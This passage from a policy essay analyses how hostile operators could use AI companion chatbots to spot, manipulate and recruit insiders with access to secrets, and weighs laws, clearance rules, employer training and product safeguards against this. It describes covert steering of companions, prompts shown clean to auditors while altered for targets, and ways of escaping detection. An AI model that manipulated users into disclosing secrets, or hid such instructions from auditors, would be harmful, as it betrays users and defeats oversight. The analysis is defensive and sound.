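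Estimating recruitment requires a further assumption about how many users would agree to spy, because someone who lets a secret slip may not intend to betray anyone. If one of the 20 people who let secrets slip would agree, the app yields one agent. But a recruiter wouldn't have to choose from these 20, since an attached user who never mentions work may still be willing to act. If one in 1,000 of the 2,000 attached users with access would agree, there are two potential agents, and the recruiter would have to find them among 1,998 people who would refuse.

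A service targeting one particular engineer would be much less likely to succeed. If all 2,000,000 users are American adults, about one American adult in 130 uses the app. At the assumed rates, one in 1,000 users with access says something useful while attached. If the engineer is no more likely than other American adults to use the app, the chance of getting something useful from them this way is about one in 130,000.

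### Compared with fake job offers

Foreign services already have a cheap way to recruit online. IC3's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a bulletin from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, describes how Chinese military intelligence recruits through job sites. Recruiters advertise for analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, and rank applicants by their likely access to secrets. Promising candidates write a trial report on a subject such as trade or China's foreign relations. The supposed client then asks for more privileged information, and the conversation usually moves to an encrypted app. Candidates receive between a few hundred and several thousand dollars for each report.

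In June 2026 the Justice Department announced the seizure of 13 websites belonging to fake consulting companies. The FBI attributed the sites to Chinese intelligence, though the people behind them denied that any foreign government was involved. According to the affidavit, they had been creating the sites since November 2023, using stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. The recruiters used AI to look plausible, but they still relied on money to attract people.

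A companion would have to work out who its user was, test their claims and find an excuse to ask for information. A fake job solves these problems because applicants identify themselves and list everywhere they have worked, and an employer has an obvious reason to ask for a trial report. The employer can also pay for the report, which tests whether the applicant can produce anything useful.

A companion might reach people who would never answer an advertisement. Someone who isn't looking for work, or who has had training on suspicious job offers, may still talk to a companion about a bad week. The companion could also wait years for the user's marriage or career to go wrong. *Штучний інтелект спростив шпигунство за керівниками технологічних компаній* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA about spying against technology companies, reports that human agents often prefer friendship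 to seduction because it arouses less suspicion. But these agents also have a professional pretext for their curiosity, because they pose as investors, customers or headhunters.

The most common objection to the companion scenario is that users know they are talking to a machine. Knowing this doesn't prevent attachment, as the people who mourned GPT-4o and Replika's old personality showed, but it probably matters more when the machine asks for something. A user can enjoy a companion's affection without believing in it, but someone asked to hand over a secret will wonder where it will go. An insider who would take a risk for a lover in danger also has much less reason to take one for software, since it can't be in danger.

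Low cost may be one advantage of using a companion. Criminals already use AI to help them run friendly conversations on a large scale. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* describes a partly automated romance scam whose internal messages suggested that it was dealing with hundreds of men in Indonesia at a time. The scammers also claimed to take thousands of dollars a day, which investigators couldn't confirm. A companion service could cost its controller even less, because subscriptions would pay for some or all of the conversations.

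Getting control of the service could cost far more than the conversations. The winning bid for Character.AI's consumer app was more than $32 million for about 21 million American accounts. Even if each account belonged to a different adult, the rates assumed above would yield 210 people who said something useful, at a rough cost of over $150,000 each, compared with the $25,000 Mallory received. A buyer would also get the business's revenue, which would lower the effective price. A thief who found an unprotected server would pay almost nothing, but would get only stored conversations and couldn't ask follow-up questions.

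Asking directly for secrets would also put the whole service at risk. Suppose the companion asked for a secret from each of the 400 attached users who discuss their work, and each user had a 1% chance of reporting the request. The chance that nobody would report it is less than 2%. One report might lead investigators to the operator, and from there to every other user the companion had approached. Recruiters can replace a fake consulting website within days after the FBI seizes it, but they couldn't easily replace a popular companion that had years of conversations with its users.

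A companion that never asked for secrets would be much harder to catch, because users would have nothing unusual to report and software filters might miss it too. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters on 250 AI-written conversations, each showing a week of a scammer winning someone's trust. The filters flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of the conversations, always because of a harmless remark, such as a friendly joke about awkwardness that was labeled harassment.

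These risks favour using the companion to choose targets and a person to approach them. If a service approached only the 20 most promising people, and each had the same 1% chance of reporting the approach, there would be about an 82% chance that nobody reported it. The recruiter wouldn't have to mention the companion. An engineer who had complained to the companion about debts might receive a well-paid consulting offer a month later, and one who missed living abroad might meet a friendly stranger at a conference. The companion's records would make the approach better informed without making it look different. If an engineer recruited this way were later caught, the case might look like an ordinary LinkedIn recruitment, giving investigators no reason to examine the companion.

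## What governments, employers and companion makers can do

Recruitment through a companion requires all five premises to hold, so a defence that reliably made one of them false would stop it. Passive collection is harder to stop because it depends on fewer of them. Most of the measures that governments, employers and companion makers have taken so far deal with self-harm, children's safety or human spies, and protect secrets from companions only incidentally.

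### Whether clearance rules cover a chatbot

The Security Executive Agent (2017), the official who sets clearance rules across the US government, requires Americans with security clearances to report any continuing relationship with a known foreign national that involves "bonds of affection", even if the two people have met only online. Clearance holders must also report any contact in which they exchange personal information with a foreign national. Someone like Slater's contact, who said she lived in Ukraine, clearly falls under this rule.

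An AI companion doesn't count as a reportable foreign contact, because the directive defines a foreign national as a person. An army captain could talk every night to a companion run from Shanghai and have no foreign contact to report, unless she knew a foreigner was writing the replies.

Two other parts of the directive could apply. Clearance holders must report unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity, including an organisation, so the captain would have to report her contact with the companion if she suspected its operator was a front. They must also report attempts to elicit classified information "regardless of means", so she would have to report a companion that asked her for missile data, whoever was behind it. The directive asks for the name of the individual involved, which she couldn't give, but she could describe the method of contact and the kind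 of information the companion asked for. A question about her debts or her commander's drinking wouldn't count, because this rule covers only classified information and other facts that the law forbids her to disclose.

A reporting duty would weaken the fourth premise, since an agency that hears about a request early can step in before the user hands anything over. People do report strangers. *Covert Connections*, an article by the US Air Force officer Lisenbee, gives a figure of more than 26,000 suspicious contact reports from defence contractors in the 2022 fiscal year. But they lose nothing by reporting an unknown recruiter on LinkedIn. A user who reports a companion may have to give it up, so the people most attached to their companions have the strongest reason to keep quiet.

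Agency heads can add their own reporting requirements, so an agency could ask about companions without a new law, and some may have started to. In ClearanceJobs' *The Security Clearance Risks of AI Companions and Chatbots* (2026), the clearance lawyer John Berry writes that questions about AI use already come up in intelligence agencies' clearance cases. He says using a companion isn't disqualifying in itself, but relying on one excessively or telling it very sensitive personal things might raise doubts about someone's judgement or how easily others could manipulate them. Guillory and colleagues also want clearance procedures to prepare for applicants who are attached to an AI.

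American agencies seem to have issued no official guidance on AI companions. Campbell wrote in Scientific American in 2023 that there were no counterintelligence guidelines for people who use chatbot apps, and little has changed since. In January 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2026) warned defence contractors about spies who exploit hiring and requests for expert advice. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) advises staff in a leaflet to report suspicious online approaches to the platform and the FBI. Lisenbee calls for better training and new laws on "virtual espionage", but is concerned with people behind fake LinkedIn profiles. Berry does warn about companions, but in one lawyer's commentary.

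### Keeping foreign companions out

Governments can do more about the third premise, control by a hostile party, than about the others. NewsUSA reports that SCSP's experts want the United States to ban companions from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, publicise the security risks, and make app stores show where each companion was developed.

There are precedents for a ban. In January 2025 the US Navy told its personnel not to use the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, for work or privately. A 2024 law aimed at TikTok lets the president act against other apps controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea if they have more than a million monthly users and let people see content that other users have made. The law might not cover a companion that offers only private conversations, but it might cover Talkie, because its users can publish characters and Usher's estimate of its American audience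 is far above the threshold.

A ban on foreign companions would not stop an intruder from stealing conversations from an American company, or an American employee from selling them. It could also push users towards smaller and less secure services. A company can develop an app in one country, own it from another and store the conversations in a third, so an insider would learn more from a label that named the owner and the place of storage than from one that named a single country.

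SCSP's experts also want the US government to explore using AI companions to gather intelligence itself. That would give it a reason to keep companions easy to exploit, much as intelligence services sometimes keep software flaws secret so they can use them.

FDD proposes a review body modelled on Team Telecom, the group of American agencies that examines foreign investment in telecommunications for security risks. Team Telecom's power comes largely from the fact that carriers need a licence from the communications regulator to operate, which companion apps don't. The committee that made Kunlun sell Grindr has a similar limitation, because it reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and not apps that a Chinese company builds itself. Congress would probably have to give any new body the power to demand records from companion operators and to restrict those that refused.

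### What the companion laws require

Lawmakers in several places have begun to regulate companions, but with different dangers in mind.

| Law | Main requirements | Relevance to espionage |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Tell users that the companion is AI if they might reasonably think otherwise; have a plan for suicidal users; remind known minors to take breaks and shield them from sexual images | None directly |
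| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Tell users that they are not talking to a human, with reminders at least every three hours in a continuing conversation; have a plan for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm | None directly |
| China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026 | Reduce emotional dependence; protect minors; intervene when users may harm themselves | National security is a stated aim, and large services need security assessments |
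| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025 | Do not use deceptive or manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm | Possible, if manipulation led someone to betray secrets |

The two American laws wouldn't hinder a hostile operator much. A companion could remind an engineer every three hours that it was software, refer suicidal users to a crisis line, and still ask about the engineer's work. Disclosure is more useful against an AI that poses as a human stranger, as in Gressel's trial, but a foreign intelligence service probably wouldn't obey a New York notice requirement.

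China comes closest to treating elicitation as a danger. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules that would have prohibited companion services from inducing users to reveal secret or sensitive information and from obstructing users who wanted to leave. Neither provision appears in FDD's summary of the final rules, so the regulator may have dropped them. FDD reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed or restructured companion features in response to the rules.

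Even an explicit Chinese ban on elicitation would do little to protect American or European insiders. China's rules apply only to services offered in China, and Chinese companies can sell a different product abroad. Within China, the ban would protect Chinese secrets from other people, but the state would have no reason to apply it to its own intelligence agencies.

The European ban has the widest potential reach, because it concerns manipulation in general. It covers techniques that are meant to impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, or that have that effect. The person must also make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a companion manipulated a German engineer into copying secret files, a resulting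 prison sentence would surely be significant harm to the engineer.

A breach of the ban would be hard to prove, because investigators would need to show that the companion's technique impaired the engineer's decision, when the engineer might also have been in debt or angry at a manager. The ban is also no use against an operator that reads what users volunteer, since nobody has manipulated them. European data protection law covers that case better, but regulators can enforce it only if somebody discovers what the operator is doing.

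In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how they make money from engagement, design their characters and use or share what users tell the chatbots. This kind of order lets the FTC study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. FDD described the inquiry as still under way in July 2026 and wants the FTC to pass its findings to the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security.

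The answers could be useful to those agencies, because questions about who can read conversations and who writes a persona's instructions are as relevant to espionage as to children's safety. But the FTC didn't send an order to MiniMax, so its findings will be least informative about the Chinese-owned companion that worries Usher.

### What AI companies have told their staff about spies

Employees of AI companies hold secrets that foreign governments want, and in the autumn of 2026 their employers became much more open about this. OpenAI trains its staff to recognise honey traps, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. One briefing describes Russian intelligence sending women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, then sending other women and men to learn what each diplomat would respond to. Workers at leading AI companies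 use privacy screens on public transport and wipe their whiteboards so cleaners can't read them.

According to the same article, Google has used an AI program called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious patterns in what employees do and which documents they open. The article also says Anthropic requires several employees to approve access to its core datasets.

An arrest at OpenAI drew attention to these measures. In October 2026, American prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. If the charges are true, the case looks more like recruitment through a job offer than a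 honey trap, and nobody has suggested that an AI companion was involved.

By November, OpenAI had turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and Anthropic had recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also told investors that people seek jobs there under false identities. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that by mid-November Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025, and OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine.

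The measures in these reports cover approaches by people, theft and access to documents, but not AI companions. An employee could complete training on honey traps and still use a companion chatbot without anyone having asked who runs it.

Advice on spotting human spies also works poorly for AI companions. In Ma's article, Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, lists warning signs for executives, including a relationship that moves unusually fast and persistent questions about sensitive business. Companions become intimate within days and ask about work because users like it, so these two signs would appear in many harmless relationships. Encouragement to keep secrets, another sign on his list, would be a better reason for suspicion. But he warns that by the time a security officer raises concerns, the executive "may already be emotionally invested and unwilling to listen".

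Training would be more useful if it began before staff became attached to a companion, and if it covered ordinary complaints as well as classified facts. An employer could tell new staff to check who owns a companion and to avoid naming their employer or describing colleagues' debts or drinking. This would weaken the second premise and cost the employer almost nothing. But training can fail, as it did with Slater, who had completed seven security courses. People turn to a companion precisely to talk about what is bothering them, and many will forget the advice when they most need it.

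Access controls can protect files even from an employee who would do anything for a companion. If several people must approve a download, that employee can't copy the file alone. This makes part of the fourth premise false. The controls work equally well against human lovers and paid spies, but they don't protect what the employee can type from memory.

Controls also slow legitimate work. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders competing this hard "can't sacrifice velocity for security". AsiaOne reports that OpenAI long kept most of its code in one huge repository that anyone with code access could see in full, although the company says it holds its most sensitive work separately. The repository's complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. Prosecutors say that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives'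 visits to Saudi Arabia. As such tools improve, each recruited employee can find more, so it becomes more important to limit what the tools will retrieve for each employee.

### Why flagging companion users would fail

An employer might prefer the simpler policy of identifying and investigating everyone who uses a companion. Suppose an organisation has 100,000 staff, of whom 5,000 use companions. Five of the 100,000 are spies, and two of those five use companions.

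| | Use a companion | Don't use one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Innocent staff | 4,998 | 94,997 | 99,995 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

In this invented example, flagging staff who use companions catches two spies and 4,998 innocent people, and misses the other three spies. Only one flagged person in 2,500 is a spy. The example favours the policy by assuming that companion users are nearly 13 times as likely as other staff to be spies, but the policy still fails because spies are so rare.

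If each investigation took ten hours, the 5,000 cases would occupy about 28 investigators for a year. A good second test would shorten the list, but most of the people left on it would still be innocent. For example, an interview that correctly identified 90% of spies and wrongly flagged only 1% of innocent people would leave about 50 innocent employees under suspicion, along with probably both spies. No interview is known to be that accurate.

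The numbers would get worse once staff learned about the policy. An innocent user might hide the companion out of embarrassment, and a spy would have a much stronger reason to. The organisation would then mainly investigate honest people who had admitted to a usually harmless habit.

Punishing employees for AI relationships could also make them easier to blackmail. In 1953 President Eisenhower signed an order that treated "sexual perversion" as a security risk, and federal agencies dismissed thousands of gay employees. Officials defended such dismissals partly by pointing to blackmail, but the threat of dismissal gave blackmailers more power. Berry worries that a foreign state could use an AI relationship for coercion, which would be easier if the employee feared punishment. A photograph of an analyst wearing a ring for a chatbot is of little use to a blackmailer if her employer already knows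 and doesn't mind.

The clearance directive could make this problem worse if officials interpreted it carelessly. It requires clearance holders to report colleagues whose apparent mental health problems might affect their ability to protect secrets, and a colleague might think loving a chatbot counts as such a problem. If the captain's friends reported her for that reason, others in her battery would be less likely to report it when a companion asked them a strange question.

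Collecting the information also creates a risk that it will be stolen. In 2015 the American government discovered that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen the records of background investigations covering about 21.5 million people. A recruiter who obtained a file showing which officials were in love with which companions could skip much of the work of spotting and assessing targets. To monitor companions directly, an employer would have to look through employees' private phones. Many countries' laws would restrict this, and it would expose details of employees' marriages and illnesses along with any secrets.

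Asking about conduct makes more sense. An investigator could ask whether someone has discussed work with any outside service, whether that service has requested information or favours, and who owns it. Someone who uses a companion carefully would have little to fear from these questions, and the investigator could also identify a person who pastes classified notes into an ordinary assistant with no attachment to it. Berry similarly writes that the concern is how a person uses a companion. People can still lie in their answers, as they can when asked about foreign lovers.

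Employers could also give people somewhere safer to talk. If Campbell is right that secrecy draws people to companions, a counsellor with the necessary clearance would meet some of the same need, because staff could discuss the work itself. But a counsellor isn't available at all hours, and staff may fear that asking for help will count against them. An in-house chatbot could answer at any time and keep conversations away from foreign operators, but few people would complain about their manager in conversations that their employer could read.

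### Safeguards in the product

Makers can weaken the second and third premises by changing what a companion keeps and how it behaves. Guillory and colleagues want companies to limit persistent personal memory by default. In Kirk's trial, memory made little difference to attachment over four weeks, so users might lose less from a limit than they expect, but it probably wouldn't make them much less attached. The main benefit would be to leave less for a thief to steal, and only if the operator also deleted old conversations. Otherwise, its archive would still contain every message that mentioned a detail the companion had forgotten, such as the user's employer.

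Storing conversations on the user's own device would remove that archive. This works best if the model runs there too, because a model on the operator's server has to receive the text to answer it. Some openly available models are small enough to run on a good laptop, but they usually converse less well than large models, and users who love a particular companion may not accept a duller version. Anyone who stole the laptop or infected it with malware could still read everything.

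As a compromise, companion makers can run a large model on a remote server that they can't look into themselves. Apple introduced such a system for some of its AI features in 2024. The device encrypts each request so that only approved servers can read it, and the server processes the text in isolation and then deletes it. Apple publishes the server software so that outside researchers can check what it does. A companion built this way would be much safer from a curious employee, a buyer of the company or a government demand for old conversations.

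Strong privacy wouldn't prevent steering, since an operator could still write the companion's instructions without being able to read its replies. It also makes manipulation harder to notice, because the people who might notice it can't see the conversation. Makers could run a detector inside the protected server that warns only the user, but the user is the person least inclined to believe the warning.

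Outside audits could address steering. Guillory and colleagues propose testing whether companions resist psychological exploitation and misuse of data. An auditor could read the system prompt, check who is allowed to change it, and see whether the model pressures simulated users. But the operator's software assembles a separate prompt for every reply, so an operator could show the auditor a clean prompt and use a different one for a particular engineer's companion. If one account in 10,000 contained a secret instruction, an auditor would have to inspect about 30,000 randomly chosen accounts to have a 95% chance of finding one, which would mean reading many people's private memories.

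A company could also publish its standing instructions, as xAI began doing for Grok after the "white genocide" episode. This helps only if users can confirm that their own companion received the same text. The company could, for example, publish a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single word, and use protected hardware to prove to the user's phone that the instructions match it. This would not cover personal memories, because they differ for every user and nobody can publish them. A false memory that the user likes talking about radar could lead the companion to ask about it, just as an instruction would.

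Rules against manipulating users when they say goodbye would be much easier to follow, since the wellness app Flourish already does without such tactics. They would remove a documented form of pressure and give users back some control over their time. They would have little effect on espionage, though, because a hostile controller who wants an engineer's trust doesn't need to make goodbyes difficult and may do better by being considerate. Guillory and colleagues also want companies to label any commercial nudging, but an intelligence service won't label the questions it asks through a companion.

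Detecting manipulation requires looking at whole relationships. The filters in Gressel's study missed most of the scammers' trust-building conversations, and a slow series of questions about work might look just as innocent. A better detector would follow a conversation for months and look for changes, such as requests that grow larger or a companion that keeps returning to one project after the user has changed the subject. Comparing accounts could also reveal, for example, a persona that asks for details about work only when the user works for a defence company.

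Such a detector would help an honest operator catch an intruder, a corrupt employee or a malicious persona author. But the operator would have to keep and examine long conversation histories, and memory limits and strong encryption are meant to prevent that. On present evidence, outsiders reading conversations are a greater danger than outsiders steering them, because thieves have already taken companion conversations and nobody has documented covert steering for espionage. That favours deleting old conversations over storing them for a detector.

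### Testing an operator that nobody trusts

A hostile operator could ignore these safeguards, or adopt the visible ones for show. Counterintelligence officers could still test such a service from outside by opening accounts for invented insiders. Each decoy would have a plausible job, money troubles and a grievance, and would mention these details only to the companion. If a stranger then offered the decoy a consulting job that fitted the details, the officers would have good reason to think somebody was reading the conversations.

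Planting decoys is one of the few defences that could expose the mixed method, in which a companion's records guide a human recruiter. In the earlier invented example, 400 attached users discuss their work. If officers added 30 decoys who looked equally attractive to a recruiter, and the recruiter picked 20 of the 430 people at random, the chance of picking at least one decoy would be about 77%.

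A real recruiter would choose more carefully. Yeo used LinkedIn, as did Mallory's recruiter, and a recruiter who found no trace of the engineer there might lose interest or realise that the account was a decoy. Officers would therefore have to create a convincing identity for each decoy and maintain it for months. They would also have to rule out an ordinary leak, since a thief could have sold the conversations without the operator's knowledge. If no stranger ever got in touch, the service might be honest, or its recruiters might still be waiting to make contact.
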